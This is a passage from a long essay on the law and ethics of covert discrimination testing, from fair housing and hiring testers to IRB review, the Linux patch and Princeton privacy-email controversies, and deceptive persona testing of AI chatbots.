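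The Seventh Circuit held that Kyles and Pierce could sue under Title VII. The statute forbids employers to classify applicants by race in ways that would tend to deprive "any individual" of opportunities, and it lets anyone who claims to be aggrieved sue. If an employer passes over an applicant because she is Black, she has suffered the wrong that Congress described, even if she never intended to accept an offer. Courts have also long treated humiliation as a real injury, and both women said they had felt it.

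But the court agreed with Williams about section 1981. To explain why, Rovner discussed a 1958 Supreme Court case about a Black man who boarded a segregated bus in Memphis, perhaps only to sue. His motive did not matter, because he really had tried to ride it. A tester who has promised to refuse the job "would never set foot on the bus", so nobody has denied her a contract.

The two courts therefore disagree less than their results suggest. Both held that section 1981 protects only people who want the contract. On Title VII, Williams acknowledged that the statute resembled the housing law in *Havens* much more closely than section 1981 did, and his ruling depended on the remedies available in 1990. Congress added damages to Title VII in 1991, too late to help Tuckett and Demps. Rovner also declined to decide whether fictitious credentials alone would defeat a claim, so Williams's harsher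 reasoning about contracts obtained by lying remains his court's view.

Levy (1995), in *In Response to Fair Employment Council of Greater Washington, Inc*, thinks that Williams defined the testers' rights too narrowly and should have let them sue under both statutes. He argues that real applicants rarely bring these claims themselves, because they seldom find out why an employer rejected them and have little lost pay to claim if they soon find another job. Between 1974 and 1985, complaints about refusals to hire fell from 12% to 6% of the charges filed with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, while complaints about discriminatory firing rose from 23% to 37%. These figures do not measure how much hiring discrimination went unreported, since employers might have improved, though it would be odd if they had improved so much at hiring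 and not at firing.

Some employers have responded by suing the tester. Kyles and Pierce had lied to the security company in Chicago about wanting the job, and it counterclaimed for fraud. Roos reports in *No Harm, No Fraud* that the foundation had trained its testers "to make positive statements about their interest in the job", but he argues that a lie which causes no harm is not fraud. *Food Lion* supports him, since even an employer that had hired and paid two impostors could not prove the kind of loss that fraud requires.

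The match is not perfect. Food Lion lost partly because it could not have counted on any new employee staying, whereas an employer who interviews a tester spends that hour because he believes she wants the job. The loss is real but tiny, and a court might well dismiss it as an ordinary part of filling a vacancy. The appeal court in *Kyles* did not rule on the counterclaim, because the trial judge had dropped it once she dismissed the testers' own case. The legal risk to testers who apply for jobs is therefore probably small but not settled.

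### Six hundred lawsuits

Kyles and Pierce signed over any damages to the foundation in advance, so that nobody could say they had a financial reason to find discrimination. Other testers have been less careful, and critics worry that testing can turn into a business that finds technical violations and settles them for money.

The case that most encouraged this worry reached the Supreme Court in 2023. Barrett (2023), in *Acheson Hotels, LLC v. Laufer*, describes how Deborah Laufer, who uses a wheelchair, searched the internet from her home in Florida for hotel websites that did not say whether the hotel had accessible rooms. Regulations under the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) require hotels to publish this information. In five years, Laufer filed more than 600 lawsuits against hotels she did not intend to visit. Most of the hotels paid her lawyer's fees and settled. The ADA gives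 private plaintiffs no damages, so the money to be made from these lawsuits was in the fees.

A few hotels fought back, and the appeal courts split evenly. Three held that Laufer had standing and three that she did not. The Supreme Court took a case about a bed and breakfast in Maine to settle the matter. Then a court in Maryland suspended one of her lawyers for defrauding hotels. According to the report on which it relied, he had demanded $10,000 in fees per case for boilerplate complaints. He had also paid six-figure sums to the father of Laufer's grandchild for investigations that the man never carried out. (An appeal court later set the suspension aside because the lawyer had not had proper notice of all the charges, and the disciplinary case was still open when the Supreme Court ruled.)

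Laufer dropped her remaining cases and promised not to bring more. The Supreme Court then dismissed the Maine case as moot, because no live dispute remained, and set aside the lower court's ruling in her favour. It did not decide whether a tester like Laufer has standing, and it warned that it might not let a future plaintiff avoid a decision in the same way.

Justice Clarence Thomas would have held that Laufer lacked standing, and his separate opinion in *Laufer* is the fullest judicial statement of the objection. He distinguished *Havens* because the statute in that case gave the tester a right to truthful information about vacancies. The ADA bans discrimination but, in his view, gives nobody a right to information. Laufer was therefore enforcing the law on the public's behalf, which is the job of officials. She sued over every violation she could find and was accountable to no one, whereas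 an official could have told the hotel to fix its website and would have had to answer for a decision to sue.

The point about accountability is good regardless of how honest Laufer's lawyers were. Thomas also argued that even if the regulation created a right to information, Laufer could not rely on it because she never meant to go to Maine. This is hard to reconcile with *Havens*, where the tester never meant to rent. He could reply that the landlord lied to that tester in particular, because of her race, while the hotel's website left out the same facts for everyone. But then Laufer's travel plans would be irrelevant, because the distinction depends on how the target treated the tester.

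Most of what went wrong in Laufer's cases had little to do with testing. She read public websites and did not pose as a customer to any hotel employee. In the Maine case at least, the hotel's lawyers did not need to rely on her word about what she found there. The abuse arose because defendants pay more to fight a suit than to settle it. Business groups nonetheless directed their complaint at testers. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Acheson Hotels, LLC v. Laufer* page describes a brief urging the Court to dismiss "abusive" claims by "uninjured" testers. On the day of the hearing, the National Fair Housing Alliance's *The Ability of Testers to Bring Lawsuits Is a Critical Component* (2023) warned that a broad ruling could weaken action against many kinds of discrimination, including bias in algorithms.

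### Groups that pay for their own injury

Individual testers escaped a ruling, but the organisations that send them have found it harder to sue. In *Havens* the Supreme Court had let a fair housing group sue because the landlord's practices had drained its resources. Williams held in the BMC case that spending money on a test does not by itself give a group standing. He called that loss "self-inflicted", since the Council could have avoided it by not testing. The Council could still sue under Title VII if it proved that the agency's treatment of real job seekers had made the Council's counselling and outreach work harder.

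The Fifth Circuit (2023) similarly ruled against a Louisiana group that had sent testers to an apartment complex over several years. The group had counted the cost of preparing and paying its testers as part of its injury. The court ordered the case dismissed, but 600 Camp's *No Standing in Housing-Discrimination Case* (2023) notes that the three judges gave three different analyses of what the group would have had to show. The same panel had recently allowed a group of anti-abortion doctors to challenge the rules for the drug mifepristone.

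The Supreme Court unanimously threw out the doctors' case in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024). The doctors' organisations had relied on *Havens* because they had spent money opposing the drug rules. The Court replied that an organisation cannot spend its way into standing. It called *Havens* an unusual case, in which the landlord's false information had directly interfered with a housing group's existing counselling service. *Access to Mifepristone Still Standing for Now, but Questions Remain* (Amunson, Pillay and colleagues, 2024) correctly predicted years of argument about what the decision meant for standing.

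Appeal courts have applied this strictly. 600 Camp's *Organizational Injury Standing* reports that a Fifth Circuit majority used it to reject a challenge that two legal aid groups and a county brought against a Texas immigration law, and treated *Havens* as limited to its own facts. The Texas case did not involve testers, but the reasoning would apply to a group whose only injury was the cost of a test.

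According to MLex's *CoreLogic beats US claims over algorithmic report on appeal* (2026), the Second Circuit held in February 2026 that the Connecticut Fair Housing Center had no standing to sue CoreLogic, which sold landlords an AI-powered tool for screening tenants. The case began when a landlord used the tool to check the criminal record of a disabled man whose mother had applied on his behalf. Orrick's *Second Circuit finds no Fair Housing Act liability, reverses FCRA ruling* (2026) notes that the tool looked for records that met criteria the landlord had chosen. The judges accepted that the Fair Housing Act could apply to a company like CoreLogic, but held that the company had not caused the denial of housing. A group that tests a chatbot could also lack standing and face a developer that blames the deployer.

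None of these rulings overturns the part of *Havens* that lets an individual sue after a landlord lies to her. In 2025 a federal trial court in the Western District of Tennessee refused a landlord's request to apply the *Alliance* limits to an individual housing plaintiff. The rulings restrict who can sue after a test, but they don't forbid testing. Williams himself suggested that the Council could publish its results and help real job seekers to sue, and Joan Elbert's evidence in *Richardson* supported two sisters who had wanted an apartment. The restriction places a substantial burden on testing groups, which must find a genuine victim who is willing to go to court, but it also addresses part of the complaint about lawsuits for profit.

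### The burden on honest businesses

Some critics accept that testers uncover discrimination but object to the burden testing places on everyone else. They argue that the courts tolerated testers as a necessary evil, and that a country should not build its enforcement of housing law around one. Employers add that some vacancies are expensive to fill. A restaurant may lose little by interviewing a tester for a kitchen job, but a professional firm may spend heavily to attract each candidate and may lose a good one while it holds a place for a tester.

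The security company in Chicago bore a cost of this kind. It offered one receptionist's job to two testers, who both declined because they had promised to. *Food Lion* gives a rough idea of the amounts. The supermarket, which had good reason to estimate high, put the administrative cost of hiring two false employees, including their lower productivity as trainees, at $1,944.62. An executive search would cost far more, so testers have good reason to stick to jobs that many people apply for, as most already do.

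The damage to trust is harder to measure. A landlord who knows that any caller might be a tester may come to resent callers. But the same suspicion deters landlords from discriminating, so a critic cannot easily ask for the deterrence without it. It is also the smallest burden for landlords who treat everyone alike, since they do not need to work out which callers are genuine.

People have fought over these costs most openly in employment, where they also disputed the federal government's own role. In 1990 the EEOC published guidance that invited testers to file complaints. Levy says this guidance started the controversy over hiring tests, which then spread through law journals and the legal press. Some supporters wanted the agency to run its own testing programme. Opponents who thought the government already enforced job discrimination law too much could point to lawsuits under it, which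 grew by 2,166% between 1970 and 1989, compared with 125% for other civil cases. Levy replies that most of those lawsuits were about firing, which testers cannot investigate.

The EEOC maintained its legal position that testers could sue, and repeated it in 1996. Its guidance concluded that they could seek both money and court orders. The agency also filed briefs in the BMC and Kyles cases, and found reasonable cause to believe that the company in Chicago had discriminated.

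This dispute complicates Thomas's objection to Laufer, which was that private testers lack the accountability of officials. The EEOC is an official body, yet it met resistance merely for offering to hear testers' complaints. Anyone who rejects private testers as unaccountable should be willing to let a public agency send its own.

### When software answers instead of a person

Some of these objections weaken when testers deceive a chatbot instead of a landlord or interviewer, because the test doesn't waste a real estate agent's time or take a place from a real candidate. The judge in *Richardson* was also reluctant to take a professional deceiver's word over the manager's, but a chatbot test usually leaves a transcript, so a court has to rely much less on either side's word. The objections apply again when the test involves a person, such as an employee who reviews a faked emergency.

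The objection about consent applies even when no human is deceived. Posner treats trespass as a wrong to the owner, whoever opens the door, and an AI company owns its computers just as Dr. Desnick owned his offices. Posner's answer to the objection also applies to AI. A chatbot that anyone can use is like the eye centre's waiting room, and a tester who asks it ordinary questions does no more than a customer would. By the same reasoning, a contractor who secretly tests a company's unreleased model while being paid to work on it is in the position of the *Food Lion* reporters.

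It is less clear whether a tester's lie amounts to fraud. A company that sues a tester for fraud must show that it relied on the lie and lost something as a result. If its sign-up form accepts any birthdate, the company may have trouble showing that it relied on a false one, and its loss may be a few cents of computing time. The claim would be stronger if a tester used a false identity to get something valuable, such as a free account reserved for schools.

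The objection that the tester has lost nothing is stronger against AI tests than against housing tests, because an adult posing as a child cannot claim the kind of humiliation that Kyles and Pierce described.

Thomas's worry about private enforcers applies even without deception, since Laufer only read websites. Automation may well strengthen it. Laufer had to find each hotel herself and tracked hundreds of them by hand, whereas a program could put the same question to thousands of companies' chatbots overnight and draft a complaint about every wrong answer.

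## The case for deception only after research review

At an American university, a researcher who wants to deceive the people she studies usually needs permission from an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that checks studies before they begin. The board considers how the study will affect the person she lies to, even if that person is a landlord who deserves little sympathy, whereas courts mostly consider whether a tester's lie broke the law or spoiled her evidence. The board normally requires consent, and the researcher has to justify deception as an exception. On this view, a covert AI test is acceptable if it carries little risk, no honest method would work and someone independent has checked both claims.

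*Revisiting Ethics in Correspondence Testing* (Zschirnt, 2016) traces the emphasis on consent to the Nuremberg Code of 1947, which followed the crimes of Nazi doctors. Social scientists had little say in later medical codes, and some resent having to work under them. But social science had its own scandals, such as Stanley Milgram's experiments of the early 1960s, in which volunteers believed they were giving a stranger electric shocks.

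The main American rule on research review is the Common Rule, which covers research that a federal agency conducts or funds. Many universities apply it to their other studies as well. It defines research as a systematic investigation meant to produce generalisable knowledge, and it largely leaves out journalism. A fair housing group that gathers evidence against one landlord is therefore not doing research under this definition. A campaign group that tests chatbots with private money does not have to seek a review board's approval either, although it could pay an independent board to review its work. Requiring review for every covert test would hold testers to a stricter standard than US courts have applied to fair housing groups.

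### Five conditions for deceiving an employer

The Common Rule has an exemption for harmless behavioural experiments, but it covers deception only if the subject has agreed beforehand to be misled. A researcher who sends employers invented applications therefore needs a board to waive consent under section 46.116. The study must meet all five conditions in the current text, from the US health department HHS (2017).

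The research must involve no more than minimal risk, which means no more harm or discomfort than people meet in daily life or in routine examinations. Reading one more CV is an ordinary part of a recruiter's day. The greater danger is that her employer learns she turned down a Black applicant and punishes her for it. Researchers therefore usually publish only totals, and Norway's national ethics committee approved one study on condition that the researchers recorded nothing specific about the people who handled the applications. Kline, Rose and Walters went further than most by grading companies by name, but a company is not a human subject, and its grade does not identify any one recruiter.

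The research must also be impracticable without the waiver. The usual argument is that recruiters who know about a discrimination study will behave better than normal. But some researchers have found honest methods. *Incentivized Resume Rating* (Kessler, Low and Sullivan, 2019) describes the method behind the open study of campus recruiters. Employers rated CVs that they knew to be hypothetical, and the researchers used the ratings to match them with real job seekers, so a dishonest answer would have brought them worse candidates. The researchers could also ask whether employers expected a candidate to accept an offer, which a correspondence test cannot measure. In Britain, *Advantages, challenges and limitations of audit experiments with constituents* describes a test of Members of Parliament in which real constituents wrote the letters and expressed their own opinions. Neither method would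 show whether a company that avoids researchers is breaking the law, so a board could still grant a waiver for that purpose. But the researcher should have to explain why an honest design will not answer her question.

If the study uses identifiable private information, the researcher must need it in identifiable form. This condition is the newest of the five, and a correspondence test can usually meet it. Recruiters' replies often include their names, but the researcher only needs to know which application each reply answers and can delete the rest.

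The waiver must not harm the subjects' rights and welfare. Defenders of testing say that hiring is not a private matter and that an employer has no right to discriminate unobserved, but a Swedish committee was not persuaded when two research teams asked in the 1990s to run correspondence tests as part of an international project. Rolf Nygren, a law professor on the committee, concluded that the risk to an employer's reputation and finances made the experiment "ethically unacceptable". The committee was also uneasy about inviting an innocent employer to do something that a coming law would probably punish. The teams did not get approval. Norwegian researchers assumed that their research council would decide the same way and never applied for funding.

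Swedish reviewers changed their position around 2005, after Sweden passed a stronger discrimination law. Three teams published tests in 2007, and all three found discrimination. A stronger law, if anything, increases the legal risk to an employer who fails a test, so the reviewers probably gave more weight to the public interest rather than deciding that the risk had shrunk.

Decisions can also differ between countries at the same time. Pedersen and colleagues proposed the same e-mail test of politicians in Germany, the Netherlands, Denmark and the United Kingdom and received three different ethical evaluations (*Ethics Audits in Cross-National Research*, 2022). The Danish team withdrew because the required changes would have damaged the research too much. SACHRP, a committee that advises the US government on research rules, reported in 2013 that American boards struggled to decide whether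 and how the waiver conditions applied. Approval is therefore useful evidence that someone has thought about the risks, but another board might well have refused.

### Why employers often never learn about the test

The remaining condition is that researchers give subjects further information afterwards "whenever appropriate". Ethics guidance normally requires this after deception. The University of Antwerp, for example, requires researchers to explain the study's true purpose clearly and says participants should be able to withdraw their data.

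Many correspondence testers never tell employers about the test, mainly to protect the employees involved. Devah Pager, a sociologist who ran employment tests, pointed out that drawing attention to a manager who appears to discriminate may harm that manager more than silence would. A German team made the same argument in 2014 and added that informing employers would not improve any minority applicant's chances. A single result can also be due to chance, so a letter telling a recruiter her result could falsely accuse her of discrimination.

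Another reason the German team did not debrief employers was that they might learn to recognise the method. Withholding the debriefing protects future studies, and a board should not count that as a benefit to the people deceived. Debriefing is possible in practice, since a Norwegian researcher later contacted the employers who had replied to his invented applicants and asked them for interviews.

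The reasons for not disclosing a test afterwards are much weaker with a chatbot. A company that hears about a dangerous answer can fix it, and no recruiter has to face having turned someone away. A staff member who dealt with an invented emergency also has a strong claim to be told. A recruiter may be happier not knowing about a test, but a moderator who spent the evening worrying about a suicidal thirteen-year-old would surely want to know that the child did not exist.

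### What researchers say in defence of the lie

The economists Riach and Rich (2004) give the best-known defence of deceptive testing in *Deceptive Field Experiments of Discrimination*. They offer four reasons: dishonesty is common in the labour and housing markets, discrimination does great social harm, a test inconveniences employers very little, and no other method is as accurate and transparent. The first reason is weak, because other employers' dishonesty does not justify lying to one who has never lied to an applicant. The other three reasons do not depend on the first.

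Riach and Rich are less willing to let researchers deceive the testers. They think such deception may harm the testers, and it breaks the professional standards of psychologists and sociologists. Their objection gives some reason to question fair housing groups' practice of not telling testers why they are visiting a particular landlord, although withholding a reason is milder than giving a false one. A researcher who plays the personas herself when testing a chatbot has no other testers to deceive.

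Zschirnt (2019), in *Research ethics in correspondence testing*, concludes that a careful test can meet "most" of the requirements in social science ethics codes. According to the earlier paper, careful researchers send each employer only a few applications, decline interviews quickly and report results in aggregate. Because some British employers run credit checks on applicants, a British team also gave its invented applicants house numbers higher than any on the real street, to avoid involving an actual resident.

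Crabtree and Dhima (2022), in *Auditing ethics*, offer boards a cost-benefit framework. Its most useful point is that a board which objects to a covert test must also consider what researchers would learn by other means. They would learn less if the alternative were a survey in which employers describe themselves as fair. The framework can also count against deception when an open study would do nearly as well.

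However, the harms of a study are hard for one board to see. After British politicians complained about e-mails from fictional constituents during the pandemic, Gaddis, Crabtree and nine colleagues defended such tests in *Sending politicians fake emails is sometimes necessary* (2021). They accepted that a wave of fake letters about a current issue might mislead an official about public opinion. They also worried that several boards might each approve a small burden on the same office without knowing about the others, so they suggested a central register of planned studies. A register would be especially useful for AI, because so many groups test the same few chatbots.

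In *Proposing a Compensation Requirement for Audit Studies*, Butler and Desposato (2022) argue that researchers should donate time or money to the communities they test and register the donation in advance. Researchers who have to give something in return for other people's time are less likely to take more of it than they need.

Experimental economists have generally been stricter, because a researcher who deceives participants reduces the trust that other researchers depend on. According to a World Bank blog post, deceived participants are less likely to return for another experiment, and those who do return behave differently. *What is considered deception in experimental economics* nonetheless found that opinions varied, and that deception seemed more acceptable when the topic was important and researchers had no other way to get the data. An AI company that has caught several academics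 using false accounts may likewise be slower to help the next one who asks openly.

### How much of other people's time a test takes

If someone spent a minute on each of the roughly 83,000 applications that Kline, Rose and Walters sent, the reading alone took about 1,380 hours, or roughly eight months of one person's full-time work. At five minutes each, the employers' 20,000 or so attempts to reach the invented applicants would add nearly 1,700 hours. (Some large employers screen entry-level applications with software, so the reading may have taken less.)

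The reading averages seven or eight minutes per vacancy, which is well within minimal risk for any one recruiter. The Common Rule's condition concerns the risk to each subject, so a study can meet it however many subjects it has. But weighing a study's burden against its benefits requires counting the total time. Here, a few thousand hours spread over 108 very large companies seem reasonable given what the public learned.

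Now suppose a researcher sends 83,000 automated messages to a chatbot. The messages use some computing time, which she may be paying for, and usually no employee reads them. *The right to audit and power asymmetries in algorithm auditing* discusses a talk by Christian Sandvig, a researcher who went to court over the right to audit websites. Sandvig argues that such audits cost a large platform almost nothing and that it would rarely notice them, whereas a landlord who is tested gives up working time.

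That is right about routine messages but not about every test. If the company's software flags one conversation in a hundred and an employee spends five minutes on each, the 83,000 messages take about 69 hours of staff time. A much smaller test of 1,000 invented suicidal crises would take about 83 hours if the software correctly flagged them all. The number of messages is therefore a poor guide to the burden, and their content can matter more.

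### Flawed patches for Linux

In August 2020, computer scientists at the University of Minnesota sent deliberately flawed code to the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Anyone may propose a change to the kernel, called a patch, which developers known as maintainers then review. The researchers wanted to know whether an attacker could get a security flaw past the maintainers. They used false identities and submitted patches that appeared to fix a small problem but introduced a more serious one. They planned to reveal the flaw after a maintainer approved a patch by e-mail and before the patch could enter the kernel.

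The researchers did not ask their review board first, because they did not think they were studying people. When they later asked, the board agreed that the project was not human research.

Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith* reports that researchers used two false accounts to send five patches. One was an ordinary fix sent from the wrong account. Of the other four, three contained real bugs, and one was valid because the researchers had botched the sabotage. Maintainers accepted none of the three buggy patches. Three patches are too few to estimate how often Linux reviewers miss an attack, so the study produced little for the trouble it caused. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research (2025)* argues that deception may not be justified in a study that would teach little even if it went perfectly.

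Other researchers objected within a few months, and four of them took their concerns to the organisers of the conference that was due to publish the paper. The larger dispute began the following April, when a Minnesota team sent five more patches from a different project. The patches were honest but poor, and a senior maintainer mistook them for another experiment. The maintainer barred the whole university from contributing, and developers began re-examining its earlier work, including fixes from people who had nothing to do with the deception. They proposed 190 reversals but later dropped most of them. According to a reader's comment under LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), 85 developers helped with the review. According to another comment, a reviewer had patiently tried to mentor one of the invented contributors.

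The researchers withdrew the paper. In an apology reproduced in Slashdot's *University of Minnesota Researchers Send Apology to Linux Kernel Mailing List*, they said they had not asked for permission because maintainers would then have been looking out for the patches, and they acknowledged wasting the community's effort. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) called the study "ill-conceived" and said that no other software was affected.

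Not everyone saw a grave ethical breach. One LWN reader thought comparisons with medical experiments trivialised the medical abuses, and pointed out that a real attacker would have sent the same patches and never admitted it. Pavel Machek (2021), a kernel developer, asked whether the Linux side also owed an apology, because it had kept describing the honest patches as malicious. These points are fair, but the reviewers still lost time to a study they had never agreed to join.

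Linux developers have since published guidelines that welcome contributions from researchers who act in good faith. *A Context-Sensitive, Outlier-Based Static Analysis to Find Kernel Race Conditions (2024)* describes a later project that followed these guidelines. The researchers looked for possible faults in the kernel, sent developers fixes for 32 of them and reported how the developers responded. Their ethics committee gave them a waiver because they would not deceive anyone.

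### Privacy questions that read like legal threats

In 2021, researchers at Princeton University and Radboud University in the Netherlands ran a covert test that reached far more people. They wanted to know how websites were handling people's new rights, under European and Californian privacy law, to ask a company for the data it holds about them. An automated system e-mailed websites under invented names. The messages asked how the site would deal with such a request, for instance what proof of identity it would want, but did not request any data.

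Many of the researchers' messages also cited the relevant law and asked for a reply within its deadline, which is 45 days in California. A large company might have passed such a message to its privacy department. But the researchers also wrote to people who ran small sites as a hobby and weren't covered by the California law. Some thought they were about to be sued, and a few paid for legal advice.

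Princeton's review board had looked at the plan beforehand and decided it was not human subjects research, because it concerned the websites' practices and did not ask for personal information. After public complaints in December 2021, the researchers stopped sending the e-mails, told recipients they could ignore them and promised to delete the data. Jonathan Mayer, the Princeton professor in charge, apologised and took responsibility.

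The false name did relatively little damage. A message with the same legal citation and deadline would have frightened a hobbyist even if a real person had signed it. The researchers would probably have learned this by showing a draft to a few owners of small websites, and a review board that had treated the recipients as subjects might have asked them to.

### People whom a review board may not count

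Both boards were applying the Common Rule, which defines a human subject as a living individual about whom a researcher obtains information, for instance by interacting with that person. The Minnesota researchers could say they were studying how Linux reviews patches, and the Princeton team could say it was studying websites' policies. The distinction between studying an organization and studying its people is a fine one. A correspondence test could equally count as a study of company policy, yet ethics committees have reviewed such tests as research on people.

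An AI test falls outside the definition even more easily, because the model is not a living individual and the researcher records nothing about any employee who reads a flagged conversation. A board could correctly find that the study has no human subjects even though several people respond to a crisis the researcher made up. Pater, Fiesler and Zimmer (2022), in *No Humans Here*, warn researchers not to mistake such a finding for ethical approval, because it means only that the study is outside the board's remit. According to *The right to audit and power asymmetries in algorithm auditing*, boards typically reply that audits of online platforms lie outside their responsibilities, and many researchers then go ahead without formal approval.

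A test can affect people other than the company's own moderators. Since September 2025, OpenAI has let parents link their accounts to a teenager's, and its staff may review signs of acute distress and alert the parent. A tester who invents both the teenager and the parent will receive the alert herself, but she still takes up the reviewer's time, possibly while a real child is waiting. If the tester has given a plausible address and the company contacts the emergency services, the police may visit a stranger. Using impossible house numbers, as the British team did, would be a sensible precaution.

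*When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* proposes a better standard for such cases. It treats deceiving a machine as less troubling than deceiving a person, but counts indirect deception of people as deception. It also says that bystanders should face little or no harm, and recommends controlled experiments where feasible. A researcher could test crisis messages on the underlying model through a developer's account, where the consumer app's alerts do not operate, but she would learn less about the product that teenagers use. If she needs the consumer app, she could run fewer conversations, stop each one once she has her answer, and promptly tell the company that the user was not real.

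These precautions do not depend on a board's ruling, and a newspaper or campaign group could adopt them as easily as a university.

### Whether the model is owed honesty

Most writing on research deception assumes that it can wrong only people, so a lie told only to software would need no justification. Some people who think AI systems may have interests of their own are less sure. If a model could suffer, a tester who put it through a thousand invented suicides would need to justify doing so, though the distress would be a more obvious problem than the lie.

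Lukas Finnveden's 2025 essay *Being honest with AIs* gives a different reason for honesty. He argues that developers may one day want to offer a model something, such as a reward for admitting that its goals differ from theirs, and the model will have no reason to believe them if they routinely lie to it. The essay therefore suggests that developers mark certain messages and never lie in them, which would leave them free to run deceptive tests elsewhere. This resembles the economists' concern about using up trust. An outside tester has not made this promise and cannot make it for the developer, so she does not break it by inventing a teenager. But if developers trained their models to suspect that distressed strangers were testers, real teenagers might find it harder to get help.

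## The case for leaving covert tests to qualified testers and public authorities

Some people think that only certain people should have the power to deceive a business, just as a police officer with a warrant may search a house that a neighbour may not enter, however good the neighbour's reasons. Review boards look mainly at the plan of a study, but on this view it matters more that the person carrying it out is trained, gains nothing from the result and answers to someone if she misuses her position.

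A moderate version of this view would let private testers deceive if they meet fixed conditions, while a stricter one would leave deception to officials. American housing law is closer to the moderate version, since the government pays private groups to test and attaches conditions to the funding. European Union law lets public authorities use cover identities.

### The federal rules for housing testers

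HUD funds tests by private non-profit groups through the Fair Housing Initiatives Program and by state and local agencies through the Fair Housing Assistance Program. HUD's *Testers* sets out the rule for private groups, section 125.107 of the federal housing regulations. Testers must have training or experience in testing. They may not have an economic interest in the outcome, be related to anyone in the case, have worked for the target or had another tie to it within the past year, or be its licensed competitor. These bans also cover the organisation that runs the test, its employees and its agents, so a group with a stake in the result cannot avoid them by hiring a tester who has none.

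The rule for state and local agencies is stricter. It also excludes acquaintances, extends the ban on ties to five years and covers competitors without a licence. An older version of this rule, HUD's *Testing* (2014), requires a testing method that HUD has approved.

The ban on economic interests has an exception that lets a tester recover damages for her own injury. Without this exception, a funded tester would have to give up the right to sue that the Supreme Court recognised in *Havens*. But it leaves her with some financial reason to find discrimination. Groups can remove that reason by having testers sign over any damages in advance, as the legal aid foundation in Chicago did.

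Until 3 May 2024, both rules also excluded anyone convicted of a felony or of any crime involving fraud or perjury. HUD's *Expanding the Fair Housing Testing Pool for FHIP and FHAP Funded Entities* (2024) removed this ban, which dated from the 1980s. HUD acknowledged that it had never explained the ban. It presumed that it had originally worried that a landlord's lawyer could use some convictions to attack a tester's truthfulness in court. HUD thought this mattered less now that testers often record their visits, because the tester's main task in court is then to confirm that the recording is genuine.

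HUD's other, more practical reason was that the ban prevented some tests altogether. In a 2005 survey, 80% of large landlords checked applicants for criminal records. A landlord might use a record as an excuse to reject a Black applicant and overlook the same record in a white one. Testing for this requires someone to apply, and testers may not put invented facts on an application, so only people with real convictions could take such a test beyond the first conversation. Some groups also told HUD that the ban made it hard to recruit testers of colour, especially in rural areas.

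HUD received 192 comments on the change. Some opponents feared that testers with convictions would take bribes from landlords or blackmail them. One commenter accepted that most felonies had no bearing on the work but argued that fraud and perjury did. HUD replied that local groups could still turn such people away, and that a group might see a forty-year-old conviction for a bad cheque differently from a recent embezzlement. The reply is reasonable, but it means HUD now relies on each group to supervise its testers well. A group that hires carelessly can end up with a convicted fraudster as its only witness in a state where testers cannot record conversations.

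This episode is relevant to proposals to limit AI testing to qualified people. A rule that admitted only professional security researchers, for example, would exclude many of the people who know how a chatbot's ordinary users talk to it. HUD's solution also suggests recruiting testers whose stories are true instead of using false personas. An adult who has recovered from an eating disorder could ask a chatbot about extreme diets without inventing a history. She would need protection from the answers, though. A real fifteen-year-old who asked about drugs would need it too, which is a good reason to have an adult play that role.

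These conditions apply only to tests paid for with federal money. *Newsday* did not have to meet them when it sent actors to estate agents on Long Island, and neither does a fair housing group that pays for a test from donations. US housing law therefore supports the claim that the government should not pay for deception by people whose evidence a court would have reason to distrust, but not the stronger claim that only qualified people may deceive a landlord.

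### Recording laws and loan applications

Recording laws also limit every tester, whoever pays her. Federal law allows a person to secretly record a conversation she takes part in, but about a dozen states, including California and Florida, generally require everyone's consent to record a private conversation. A secret recording that is lawful in New York may therefore be a crime in Miami. In the stricter states, testers often have to rely on their written reports, so their honesty becomes important again.

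Someone who types to a chatbot mostly avoids this problem, since the conversation leaves a transcript. The law is less clear for phone calls to a company's AI voice agent, because legislators wrote most recording laws with two human speakers in mind, and the software may transfer the call to an employee partway through. A careful tester in California would ask for consent to record, or take notes instead.

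The law is stricter about loan applications. Section 1014 of the federal criminal code makes it a crime to knowingly make a false statement to influence a federally insured bank or another lender it lists, with penalties of up to 30 years in prison and a $1 million fine. In *United States v. Wells* (1997), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors do not have to prove that the false statement was material, meaning that it could affect the lender's decision. A tester who invented an income on a mortgage application could not safely argue in her defense that the figure made no difference.

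Mortgage testers therefore stop before the formal application. They ask a loan officer what loans are available and on what terms, then leave. These visits can show that the officer encouraged a white borrower and discouraged a Black one with the same finances. Investigators have to examine real applications to learn whether the bank would have approved both loans.

A bank's own chatbot might answer general questions about mortgages and then start collecting details for an application in the same conversation. A tester should stop when it does, as she would with a loan officer, though the change from enquiry to application may be harder to notice with a chatbot.

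### When the tester is a competitor

In June 2026, WIRED reported that contractors for Meta had posed as teenagers to test chatbots that compete with Meta's own. The Center for Countering Digital Hate used the same basic deception in its ChatGPT study. Anyone who accepts the Center's study but objects to Meta's project therefore needs a reason other than the false persona, and the housing rules supply some.

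Meta would most obviously fail the ban on competitors, at least in the version for state and local agencies. The version for private groups bars only licensed competitors, which makes sense for estate agents but would exempt Meta only because chatbot companies do not need a licence. The reason for the ban still applies to Meta, since a company that tests its rivals can choose questions that its own product answers well.

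Meta would also have trouble with the ban on economic interests. If a rival's chatbot gives a teenager dangerous advice, Meta may gain customers, or at least a reply to critics of its own record. The contractors may earn the same whatever they find, but the rule covers the organisation as well as the individual tester. Some contractors might also fail the ban on recent ties if they had worked for a tested company within the past year. Meta could easily meet the training requirement and probably afford better training than a small charity.

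There is some case for letting competitors test. Companies often buy each other's products to see how they work, and if Meta used the results only to improve its own protections for teenagers, its bias would do less harm. HUD's rules are meant to produce evidence that a court can trust, which a company doesn't need if it accuses no one. But teenagers who use the rival chatbots would benefit only if Meta also told the rivals about the dangerous answers.

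American law even relies on competitors to enforce it in some areas. The Lanham Act lets companies, but not consumers, sue for false advertising. Competitors have the money and the motive to bring these cases. But a company that sues must prove its claim in court, where its rival can examine the evidence. If Meta wanted to publish findings about another company's chatbot, it could accept a similar check by giving every transcript, including the harmless ones, to an outsider with no stake in either company.

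### European officials with cover identities

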